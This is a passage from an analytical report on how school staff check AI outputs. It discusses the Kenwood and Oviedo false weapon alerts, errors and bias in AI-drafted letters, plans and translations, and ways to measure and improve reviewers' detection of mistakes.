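The four pupils, one of whom is still at the school, sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and several police officers. The pupils allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and a court order that would stop the district using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on their claims.

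They are also suing the head of school safety, one of the three officials who correctly cancelled the alert. Whatever the court decides, the suit shows that a reviewer who makes the right decision may still have to answer for what happens next, especially if he also runs the department responsible for the process.

Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* quotes Len Kamdang, one of the pupils' lawyers, as saying the case is about how people let AI "substitute for their judgment". The three officials rejected the AI's conclusion within two minutes, so this doesn't describe them. It may describe the principal, but her reported doubts suggest another explanation. Like the child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania, she may have feared missing a danger much more than responding unnecessarily.

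Omnilert has apologised to the pupils. In October 2025 it said the system had "operated as designed", and it now stresses that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". These statements put the blame on the district, which is partly fair, because the company says it notified everyone who had received the alert that it had been cancelled. But the design of the messages was part of the problem if a principal could open an alert ten minutes after it was cancelled and still think it was active.

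Myriam Rogers, the superintendent at the time, also said that the program had worked as intended. She described a process in which a person must verify a threat before police respond, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*. The response at Kenwood did not follow that protocol. The district declined to comment on the lawsuit to WMAR-2 News. It later told TMZ that it uses Omnilert in all its schools as one part of its approach to safety (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

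### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, software from another company, ZeroEyes, made a similar mistake at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. It flagged a pupil who was carrying a clarinet and wearing a military costume for a themed dress-up day. The school went into lockdown and police searched the classrooms, The Washington Post reported.

ZeroEyes has analysts check each image before it alerts a school or the police, so a person had presumably looked at the clarinet and thought it might be a rifle. The alert described a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. The company's co-founder Sam Alaimo denied that the alert was an error and said it was better to send the police than not to. By that standard, an analyst who is unsure should always raise the alarm, and their check will stop only obvious mistakes.

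In Florida, as at Kenwood, people who looked at the image later judged it better. While an officer was searching the school, dispatchers told him that the weapon might be a band instrument. He found the pupil hiding in the band room with other children.

The Florida correction reached the officer because it came from the dispatchers who were already directing him. At Kenwood, the cancellation went out through Omnilert, while the principal's report went to the school's police officer and then to the precinct. Ten people in the police department had received the alert, and one of its sergeants had helped cancel it, but the officers in the patrol cars still treated the threat as real.

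### Who may act on an alert, and who may reopen it

The simplest way to prevent another incident like the one at Kenwood would be to send principals only the alerts that the district's reviewers have validated. Under that rule, the principal would never have seen the picture of Allen. But in a real shooting, the alert would reach her a minute or two later, and people could die before she locked the doors.

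A district could instead send her the alert at once, marked as unreviewed, and let her take precautions inside the building while the reviewers decide whether to call the police. A lockdown frightens children, as it presumably did in Florida, but it is much less dangerous than sending armed officers to confront a teenager. Anyone who sees a gun or hears a shot should call the police immediately, whatever the software shows.

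A cancellation should also change the original alert, because a separate text message leaves that alert looking the same as before. If the principal had opened the link and found "Cancelled at 7:06" written across the image, she could hardly have missed it, and any screenshot she sent would have shown it too.

The cancellation must also reach people who were not on the original list. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The precinct could have phoned the safety office before or while it sent the cars and learned that three people had already dismissed the alert. The first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, which was enough time for a short call.

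Reviewers can be wrong, and cancelling an alert about a real gun would be far worse than what happened at Kenwood. Someone at the school should therefore be able to challenge a cancellation, but should have to speak to the reviewers first unless there is immediate danger. New evidence is the best reason to reopen an alert. The principal had only the images that the officials had already judged, but the coach who gave Allen the crisps might have settled the matter quickly.

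The same problem can arise with less dramatic alerts. Suppose the monitoring software in the invented English school emails the boy's sentence about wanting to die to both the safeguarding lead and his head of year. The lead finds that it comes from an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* and closes the alert. The next morning, the head of year opens the original email and phones the boy's parents, who spend the day terrified.

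The software's records would show only that the lead had correctly dismissed a false flag. Omnilert's records for Kenwood probably show no failure either, since the district says nobody took any further action in the system after the cancellation. To find such failures, a school would have to compare its closed alerts with the calls staff later made to parents and the police.

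## Checking generated letters, reports and records about pupils

A generated letter or report stays on a pupil's file, and other adults may rely on it years later. Reviewers can find many of the mistakes in these documents only by comparing each claim with a record. Some reviewers can't do this, such as a teacher asked to check a letter in Somali who doesn't read the language.

### An attendance letter with three errors

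The form tutor at the invented English school gives the school's AI tool part of her attendance spreadsheet and asks it to write to the parents of a boy called Daniel. It produces this draft:

> Dear Mr and Mrs Shaw,
>
> I am writing about Daniel's attendance this term. He has missed nine days of school since September, and we have not received an explanation for any of them. Good attendance will make a real difference to Amelia's progress, and we would like to work with you to improve it. Please call me if there is anything we should know.

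A quick read will probably catch the name "Amelia", because the rest of the letter is about Daniel. The other two errors fit the letter, so a reader can find them only by checking the register, which shows that Daniel missed two days and that his mother phoned on both mornings to say he was ill.

Amelia, the next pupil in the spreadsheet, is the one who missed nine days without explanation. Her name was a clue that the tool had read the wrong row. Correcting the name and sending the letter would remove the only visible sign to the tutor that the facts belong to another child.

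Staff can't judge the accuracy of an AI-generated letter by how well it is written. That works to some extent with a colleague's letter, because someone who rushed the facts probably rushed the spelling too. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, Prothero (2025) reports that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says AI tools can produce "misleadingly polished" plans for disabled pupils. CADRE's American guide, *Parents Guide to Using AI for Advocacy* (2026), includes a similar warning that AI documents can sound official and still contain serious errors.

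With the register open, a teacher can check the claims in Daniel's letter in less than a minute. A school report might contain a dozen claims about marks, homework and behaviour. For a class of 30, that is 360 claims, which would take an hour and a half to check at 15 seconds each. Many teachers will be tempted to read the reports through without checking each claim.

### Errors that tracing can miss

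Tracing each sentence to a record doesn't show what the draft leaves out. A report might correctly say that a girl reads below the level expected for her age, but omit that she has made two years' progress in one. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Before looking at the draft, the teacher would have to read the girl's records and ask what her parents need to know.

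A true statement can also go to the wrong reader, for instance if a letter home mentions something that a pupil told the school counsellor in confidence. Checking the letter against the counsellor's notes would not catch this, because the statement is accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which Tse and colleagues tested GPT-4's replies to messages sent by patients aged 12 to 17 or by adults using linked accounts. GPT-4 identified only 76% of the adults' messages as coming from an adult, but it disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases.

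AI has more room to make things up in plans for disabled pupils. In the United States, an individualized education program (IEP) is a legally binding document that sets out a pupil's needs, goals and support. In a survey of 275 special education teachers, 57% had used AI to help with IEPs or similar plans in 2024–25, up from 39% a year earlier (Education Week, 2025), though they may only have asked it for ideas. Federal law requires each plan to be individual, according to Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025).

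Georgetown University students tested demonstration versions of two IEP generators for Foo Law Lab's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025). When a prompt left out a pupil's year group, one tool stated in its output that it would assume fifth grade. The other wrote that autistic pupils had sensory problems that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The assumed grade is easy to spot, but the sensory problems look right to anyone who doesn't know the child, because many autistic pupils do have them. Both tools also set most goals at 80% success regardless of the pupil, a practice that critics have also complained about in plans written by people.

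In England, the local authority writes a pupil's education, health and care plan using advice from the school and other professionals. If the school's advice includes a difficulty that an AI invented and a teacher approved, the official who drafts the plan has little reason to doubt it.

### How often reviewers catch the errors

None of the studies described here measured how often school staff catch errors in generated letters. The nearest evidence is a study of doctors, described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. All but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error in it, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

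According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with the errors properly. If these ranges cover the four drafts, only 25% to 35% of doctors caught the error in each draft. About six doctors per draft must have edited it but left the error in place. A school that treated edits as proof of checking would wrongly conclude that these six had checked the draft properly.

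Checking absences against a register is easier than recognising a medical error. But more than a fifth of the doctors' drafts contained errors, and the tutor may be less alert if errors in her drafts are rare. The study had twenty doctors answer imaginary patients, so it can't be used to estimate a school's detection rate, but it does show that professionals can miss serious errors in a draft they are about to send.

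AI drafts did much better in another experiment. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six doctors in Seoul to write notes on 50 emergency cases without AI, and later to edit AI drafts for the same cases. Other doctors, who didn't know how each note had been produced, rated the notes for correctness out of 5. The notes written without AI averaged 4.20, the edited drafts 4.38 and the unedited drafts 4.45. Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less correct.

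Only one of the 50 AI drafts contained an invented fact, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. All six had written their own note on the same patient at least an hour earlier, so they had a better chance of noticing an error than a tutor who hasn't looked at the register. Six drafts left something out, but the doctors' own notes omitted the same item in 21 of 36 cases. A fair test of a school's AI letters would compare them with letters that busy staff write themselves, since staff also make mistakes, such as copying from the wrong row.

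The number of errors depends on the tool and the task. *What's Going On With Me* tested GPT-4 on rewriting hospital letters in plain language for patients, and found that 31 of 860 sentences (3.6%) were medically wrong. If errors occurred at random at that rate, about half of all 20-sentence school reports would contain at least one. Current models may well do better. GPT-4 also added information that wasn't in the original letter in 24% of sentences. General medical facts can be useful to a patient, but any information added about a pupil needs a source.

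Thorough review can work, but it takes time. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that speed, a tutor would need two and a quarter hours for 30 letters. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can leave doctors with more editing to do. A tutor who is short of time has a reason to leave such errors and details in.

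### Behaviour plans that change with the pupil's name

A bias in behaviour plans may appear only when somebody compares many plans, as with the gap between ethnic groups in ChatGPT's essay marks. In 2025, Common Sense Media tested tools from Google and MagicSchool that suggest how to manage a pupil's behaviour. The researchers described a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same description 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with white people and 50 times with names they tend to associate with Black people, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

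For Annie, Google's tool recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" and consistent praise or rewards. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression, with rewards for good behaviour. Kareem's plan didn't mention rewards. Torney told Prothero that the plans for Black-coded names seemed "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. He noticed the differences only when he compared the two full sets.

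Suppose a tool recommends praise in 80% of plans for pupils with white-coded names and 60% of plans for pupils with Black-coded names. A teacher who gets a plan for Kareem without praise can't tell whether his name was the reason, because 20% of plans for pupils with white-coded names also leave it out. If she generated five plans for each group over several years, she would expect praise in about four of one set and three of the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 50 plans in each set, she would expect 40 and 30, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

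Every teacher in a district could approve a plan that is sensible on its own, even if the plans taken together gave Black pupils less praise. Probably only the supplier, the district or an outside researcher would have enough plans to find the pattern.

Google and MagicSchool said they couldn't replicate the result, although Google switched off its shortcut to the behaviour prompt while it did more testing. The dispute is hard to judge because Chalkbeat and Prothero give examples of the differences but not their size. Foo Law Lab never got the same plan twice from an identical prompt, so three examples prove little. For the same reason, a company that tried only a few names could miss a real bias.

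MagicSchool tells teachers not to enter pupils' names, which should help if the bias comes from the name, but other clues, such as the pupil's gender, may remain. Foo Law Lab gave MagicSchool's IEP generator descriptions of two autistic pupils that were identical except that one was a boy and the other a girl. Neither description mentioned any interests, but the tool wrote that the boy had strengths in technology and science, and it didn't direct the girl towards those subjects.

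Comparing documents might also expose bias in plans that people wrote. *Unforgetting the Families Who Built Special Education* used a language model to analyse 36 IEPs and found more jargon and distancing language in Black pupils' plans than in White pupils'. The sample was small, and pupils with different needs may require different language. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI for IEPs, behaviour plans or progress reports, because these documents must combine information from many sources over a long time.

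### Translations that the sender can't read

If the tutor corrects Daniel's letter and has software translate it into Somali, she can't tell whether the translation still includes "two days". *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested AI translation on 34 sets of instructions that a children's hospital in Seattle had given to families. Professional translators graded AI and human translations of the text, divided into 148 short sections, without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could affect a child's care.

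| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In one translation, a warning that surgery might cause "changes in sensation" became "changes in poetry". A parent would probably notice that mistake. Another translation left out the instruction to take medicine when a child felt unwell, and a parent who couldn't read the English would have no way to know it was missing.

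The hospital used a specialised translation program rather than a language model, and newer systems may be much better. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that leading language models preserved meaning about as well in languages with little available training text as in widely used ones, but it used standard patient leaflets. Martos and colleagues chose instructions that staff had issued because these are often less clear and harder to translate. A tutor's hurried letter is more like those instructions than like a leaflet.

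Results also depend on whether researchers count errors by sentence or by paragraph. *Beyond translation* reports that Kong and colleagues (2025) found ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. But if one sentence in ten were wrong, about a third of four-sentence paragraphs would contain an error.

School jargon could cause problems in translation too. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, translators noted that some AI translations left "PCP", the American abbreviation for a family doctor, in English or used a term that Brazilian patients wouldn't recognise. English schools write to parents about the SENCO, who coordinates support for special educational needs, and a literal translation of that title may mean nothing to some parents.

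The tutor could ask a second program to translate the Somali back into English. This might reveal "poetry", but the second program could also introduce a mistake or turn a bad translation into correct English. A bilingual colleague or professional translator is a far better reviewer. ASCD's *From translation to transcreation* suggests that American schools without one ask their district's translation service. The tutor shouldn't ask Daniel to check a letter about his own absences, even if he is the only Somali speaker she knows.

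American health rules require a human to review machine translations when accuracy is essential or the text is critical to someone's rights. SameGoal, which sells special education software, quotes a law firm's opinion that schools must still have a qualified person review and edit machine translations of essential information, even though the federal government has withdrawn guidance on the subject. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* warns that such a requirement can leave families without any translation when no translator is available. An unchecked translation of a snow-day notice is probably better than a notice only in English. But before sending a letter that proposes to remove a child's support, the school should find a translator or interpreter.

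### Notes from children's social work

A safeguarding lead may also rely on a record that somebody else's AI tool wrote. Many social workers now use software that records a conversation and turns it into notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 people about these tools, mostly social workers in England and Scotland. Its researcher Oliver Bruff described the findings in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

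In one case, the software wrote that a person had experienced suicidal thoughts, though nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage. Other notes contained wrong names, or covered the weather and pets when the important point was a child's distress at their parents' arguments. One social worker described the language her tool used about children as "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

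Some of the social workers checked their notes line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for obvious errors. Nobody reported leaving AI errors in their own records, but some were worried about errors in their colleagues' records. Reviewers can't report mistakes they didn't notice, so their confidence in their own work is weak evidence that it is accurate.

Bruff says it is hard to know how common these errors are, because councils have mostly measured how much time the tools save. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the webinar that staff in a pilot there saved up to nine hours a week. His council requires staff to edit every note and managers to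 check the quality of records. The managers' checks are probably more useful, because many of Biro's doctors edited a draft without removing its error.

A social worker can compare the note with her memory of the conversation if she checks it soon afterwards. The safeguarding lead who receives it three weeks later can't do this, because she wasn't there. If the invented suicidal thoughts had stayed in the note, a careful lead could have traced a sentence in a school report back to the note and concluded that the sentence was true. To find the error, she would have needed to ask the social worker, or read the transcript if the council had kept it.

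Families care whether someone checks an AI's summary. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,127 carers in England read about a needs assessment. Jed Meers of the University of York told the webinar that the carers had a much lower opinion of the process when the scenario didn't mention that a social worker had checked the AI's summary. The carers couldn't tell how thorough the check was.

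### Letters that start a formal process

A letter that starts or supports a formal process needs a much closer check than a reminder about PE kit, because officials may later treat what it says as evidence and parents may have a limited time to reply. The worst likely result of an error in the reminder is that a child brings the wrong kit, so a quick read is enough.

Under England's national framework, introduced in August 2024, schools must consider a penalty notice when a pupil has ten half-day sessions of unauthorised absence within ten school weeks. Nine unexplained days could amount to 18 sessions. Daniel's two days of illness do not count towards the ten, because the school had authorised them. Staff should use the register to decide on a fine, so they might catch the error then. If they don't, the false letter on his file will look like a warning that his parents ignored.

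Omissions matter especially in formal letters. When an English school suspends a pupil, it must tell the parents the reasons, the length of the suspension and their right to make representations to the governors. A draft that leaves out this right can still read well, so the head has to check each draft against a list of what the law requires.

Although the sender is responsible for most of these documents, other people are often better placed to find particular errors:

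| Document | Who usually checks it | Who can find its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance letter | The tutor who sends it | The tutor, with the register open |
| School report | The class teacher or tutor | Teachers who know the pupil's work, with their records |
| Behaviour plan or IEP | The teacher who drafts it, often with colleagues | People who know the pupil for the facts, and somebody who compares many plans for bias |
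| Education, health and care plan | The local authority, with the school checking its own advice | The professionals who gave the advice, and the family |
| Translation | Often the sender, who may not read the language | Somebody fluent in both languages |
| Social work note | The social worker | Somebody who was in the conversation |

Parents can often correct factual errors that no teacher would notice. They can correct an IEP or an education, health and care plan before it becomes final. Daniel's mother would know at once that he hadn't missed nine days, but she would see the letter only after the school sent it. If she read it in a bad Somali translation, she might not be able to tell whether the mistake was in the register, the English letter or the translation.

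## Measures that could improve checking, and how to test them

It is better for a school to catch a mistake like the one in Daniel's letter before his parents receive it. For marks, the best-supported way to catch mistakes is probably to have reviewers decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer, but this uses up most of the time the AI saves. Explanations and short training sessions take less time, but the evidence for them is weaker. Few of the experiments tested school staff, so a school that adopts any of these measures has to test whether it works there.

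### Judging the work before seeing the AI's answer

A teacher can avoid anchoring on the AI's mark by writing down her own before she sees it. If the two differ by more than a mark or two, she reads the essay again.

In research reviewed by *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, withholding the AI's recommendation or making people commit to a judgement before they saw it reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three similar measures failed in a study of psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Predicting whether a patient will become violent is closer to a safeguarding lead's work than to marking, so judging first may help least with safeguarding decisions, where mistakes matter most.

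People can also stick to a first answer that is wrong. In an experiment with 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people seem to have kept their answers whether or not they should have.

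The main drawback is that the teacher still marks every essay from scratch and saves time only on writing comments. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a semester-long field experiment in which university teaching assistants worked this way, grading each assignment before receiving the AI's draft feedback.

A quicker version is to hide the AI's mark on 15 of 150 essays, chosen at random. Marking those at ten minutes each and checking the others at three minutes each takes about nine and a quarter hours, instead of 25 for marking them all. This shows how much the AI influences the teacher, but it doesn't protect the other 135 pupils from that influence. If, over several sets of essays, the marks she gives without help are consistently higher than the ones she approves, the AI is probably lowering her marks. For a letter, judging first adds almost no time, because the tutor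 only has to look up Daniel's absences before she opens the draft.

### A second independent reader

A second reader is most useful if she sees neither the AI's mark nor the first reader's. According to *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), exam boards already have two examiners mark some long answers without seeing each other's marks. Some boards then award the higher mark unless the gap is too large, while others use the senior examiner's mark.

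*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes an editor who found 15 major errors in scripts that journalists had produced with an AI tool. Eleven of the errors came from the AI, and the journalists had accepted them and filmed the scripts. The count excludes any errors the editor also missed.

Whether a second reader improves marks depends on what happens when the readers disagree. The table uses the invented reviewers from the first section, who correct 60% of wrong marks and change 2% of correct marks to wrong ones. They check 10,000 marks, of which 500 are wrong, and the two readers make their mistakes independently.

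| Who can change a mark | Wrong marks missed | Correct marks spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Either of two readers | 80 | 376 | 456 |
| Two readers, only if they agree | 320 | 4 | 324 |

If either reader alone can change a mark, adding a second reader makes marking less accurate, because together they wrongly change so many correct marks. A school should change a mark only when both readers would change it, or ask them to discuss the essays they disagree about. Either reader alone should be able to keep a safeguarding flag open, because wrongly dismissing a real one is much worse than following up a false one.

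Two people checking the same output tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reader catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reader catches 60% overall, but 25% of the errors get past both, compared with 16% if their mistakes were independent. Each may also read less carefully because somebody else is checking. Since a second reading at least doubles the staff time, it makes most sense for formal letters, dismissed flags and marks that could move a pupil to another set.

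### Sending only some cases to people

A school can save time by having people read only the cases where the AI is uncertain. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a similar approach for high-stakes university exams, in which instructors accept full marks given by the AI and spend their time on partly correct or ambiguous answers.

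If the AI gives full marks to 60 of 150 answers and teachers accept those marks without reading the answers, they have 40% fewer to read. But if three of the 60 deserved less, nobody will find out, because a pupil with full marks has no reason to complain. A school that uses this method should check a random sample of the answers it accepted. It can't use the method for coursework, because JCQ's rules require a person to review all of it.

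The AI's estimates also have to be uncertain in the cases it is likely to get wrong, and even confident estimates can be wrong. Staff should probably judge uncertain cases without seeing the AI's estimate, because the radiologists in the X-ray experiment became less accurate when they saw estimates in the uncertain middle range.

Checkers can avoid relying on the AI's confidence by choosing cases according to what depends on them. If the essay marks help to decide pupils' sets, a teacher could carefully re-mark the essays of the 30 pupils closest to a boundary, which takes five hours. This would miss a pupil whose mark was so wrong that she no longer appeared close to a boundary.

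### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Knows Best?*, the experiment on judging tutors' praise, tested both possibilities with 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers. When the AI was wrong, the tutors followed it 66% of the time if they saw only its verdict and 75% of the time if they also saw its reasons. They got 52% of such items wrong without AI, so its advice caused only some of their errors.

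Reading the reasons also increased the tutors' time on each item from about six seconds to about ten, and neither group became significantly more accurate. Highlighting the relevant words didn't significantly increase reliance on wrong advice, but it slowed people down just as much.

Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, they reduced it only under this condition. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, while sources helped them accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones.

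The tutor therefore needs a link from "nine days" to the row in the register that the AI used. She would see at once that the row was Amelia's. A paragraph about why attendance matters would make the letter more persuasive without helping her check it. For an essay, the tool could quote the sentences behind each criticism, but the teacher would still have to read the rest of the essay to see what the tool had missed. The trial that Goulas and colleagues have planned should show whether short reasons help teachers.

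The evidence on confidence scores is a little more encouraging. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper about online shopping, cites research on housing estimates in which seeing the AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with something like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording.

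A confidence score helps only if it is accurate. A school can test this by taking 100 essays that the AI marked with 90% confidence and having teachers mark them without seeing the AI's marks. If the AI was right about only 70, the teachers should ignore its confidence scores.

### Making corrections easy

An experiment with emissions figures by Beck and colleagues suggests that making corrections easier could increase both good and bad changes. A reasonable compromise is to make agreeing take as much effort as disagreeing. For example, a marking tool could require the teacher to type a mark for every essay, even when it matches the AI's suggestion. This would add perhaps five seconds per essay, or about 12 minutes for 150 essays.

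It also helps if the tool identifies the exact fault it suspects in an answer. In a randomised trial with university teaching assistants, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) found that the assistants thought overly strict judgements were easy to correct, because they could look for whatever the AI had flagged as missing from the mark scheme's requirements. This was their impression, though, and the Greek teachers left about half of a harsh error in place even when they had a list of the correct answers.

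The assistants still spent much of their time checking suggestions one by one. If a tool rewrote its comments when a teacher changed a mark from 11 to 15, she wouldn't have to rewrite them herself, but she would have to check the new paragraph.

Dismissing a safeguarding flag is usually the easier choice, so the software could ask the lead to type a short reason before closing one. Each reason might take 20 seconds, so 200 false flags would add just over an hour of work. A lead who got tired of this might start typing "no concern" every time.

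### Training

The cheapest training is a page of advice about AI, but the best test of this with school pupils had discouraging results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19 one of two texts. One only introduced ChatGPT, while the other also explained how it works, its limits and how to use it well. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text. All the pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong.

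| | Longer text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Correct recommendations ignored | 37% | 19% |

The difference in the top row was not statistically significant, but the one in the bottom row was. The longer text seems to have made pupils more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them much better at telling when it was wrong. That would do more harm than good with a marking tool that was right 95% of the time.

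With only 36 pupils, the study can't show that the text failed to help them reject wrong advice. The published averages and spreads are consistent with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise in acceptance of wrong recommendations. The pupils who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so a school that judged its training by a feedback form could easily have considered this a success.

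Longer or more specific training may do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that pupils in grades 8 and 9 judged AI answers more accurately after a two-hour workshop, at least in the short term. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment in which a brief warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. A similar warning would tell teachers which mistakes their marking tool makes, such as taking off points for things that aren't in the mark scheme.

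None of these studies trained school staff. Megalokonomou and her colleagues on the Greek experiment are developing a programme for teachers, but Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reported no results from it in August 2026. Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. A two-hour session for 60 staff would take 120 staff hours, so a school should find out whether staff catch more errors afterwards.

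### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Exam boards use a version of this to check their examiners. Senior examiners agree the marks for some real answers, called seeds, and the board mixes these into other examiners' work without identifying them. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), an examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop and retrain, and the board may check their earlier marking. Rhead and colleagues report that seeds typically make up about 5% of the work.

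A school could choose essays from previous years, have two experienced teachers agree the marks, and then attach AI marks that are wrong, some too high and others too low. The errors need to resemble those the tool really makes, not just obvious ones such as a mark out of the wrong total. Because the essays are old, no current pupil can receive a planted mark.

If English teachers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. At a true rate of 36%, they would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or more, and at 81%, only a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or fewer. The school would know that its teachers miss a fair number of errors, but not whether they catch most of them.

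If they caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to roughly 53% to 67%. A department could collect that many over a few years, though the tool might change in the meantime. The true uncertainty would be somewhat wider than the interval suggests, because results from the same teacher are not independent.

The school should also plant correct marks, to measure false overrides. If the teachers leave all 20 correct marks alone, their false override rate could still be as high as 15%. In the first section's example, review did harm once that rate passed about 3.2%. The school could be reasonably confident that the rate was below that level only if the teachers reviewed about 95 correct marks and changed none of them.

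Reviewers would need under six hours to check 20 planted errors and 95 correct marks at three minutes each. Senior staff would also need time to agree the marks, and their agreement doesn't guarantee that a mark is right. In physics in 2015, examiners gave exactly the agreed mark to about 95% of seeds (answers already marked by senior examiners), according to Rhead and colleagues' figures. Essay markers disagree much more, so an English department should count only clear differences as errors.

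Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose similar tests for any organisation that uses AI advice. They compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. They warn that drills can cause real harm, damage morale or make people distrust good advice, and recommend explaining the purpose to staff afterwards. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't show that the drills improve checking.

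In one example, a medical student passes only by reporting every planted mistake. That standard is too strict for judging individual teachers, because a teacher who catches 90% of errors would have only a 12% chance of catching all 20 planted in a test. The school should use the results mainly to decide whether its checking procedure works, and should tell staff in advance that tests will happen.

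Planted safeguarding alerts need more care, because a false report of a suicidal pupil could distract the safeguarding lead from a real one. Hunter and colleagues advise using a separate training environment when a live test is too dangerous. The school could use an invented pupil's account, warn the monitoring company and make sure the test alert cannot reach the police. It should also track what happens after the lead closes the alert, because officials at Kenwood correctly cancelled theirs and the police still came.

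### Re-checking a random sample

Planted errors show how well staff catch mistakes, but the school also needs to know how many real errors get through. It can estimate this by re-checking a random sample of reviewed outputs. The re-checker should not see the AI's mark or the one the teacher approved, or they will be anchored in the same way.

Finding no errors doesn't mean there are none. If a share *p* of all outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is about (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

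(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 60 re-marked essays contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/60, or 5%. In the invented example, 5% of the AI's marks were wrong before anyone reviewed them, so ten hours of re-marking would not have shown that review had achieved anything. To bring the limit down to 1%, the school would need to re-mark 300 essays without finding an error, which would take 50 hours. Re-checking letters is much quicker, because somebody can compare 300 absence figures with the register in an afternoon.

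If the sample contains errors, the school can use it to estimate the error rate. Eight errors in 200 outputs would give an estimated rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%.

This method can't find the rare pupils whom monitoring software misses. In the invented district of 10,000 pupils, two of the 9,782 whom the software didn't flag were at serious risk. To bring the upper limit down to that rate, the district would have to assess nearly 15,000 pupils, more than it has, and find none at risk. It would also have to read the private writing of thousands of children who had given no cause for concern.

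### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The share of outputs that staff change is easy to count, but it has the same weakness as the agreement rates that the ICO once suggested looking at. In each of these invented cases, teachers change 30 of 1,000 marks:

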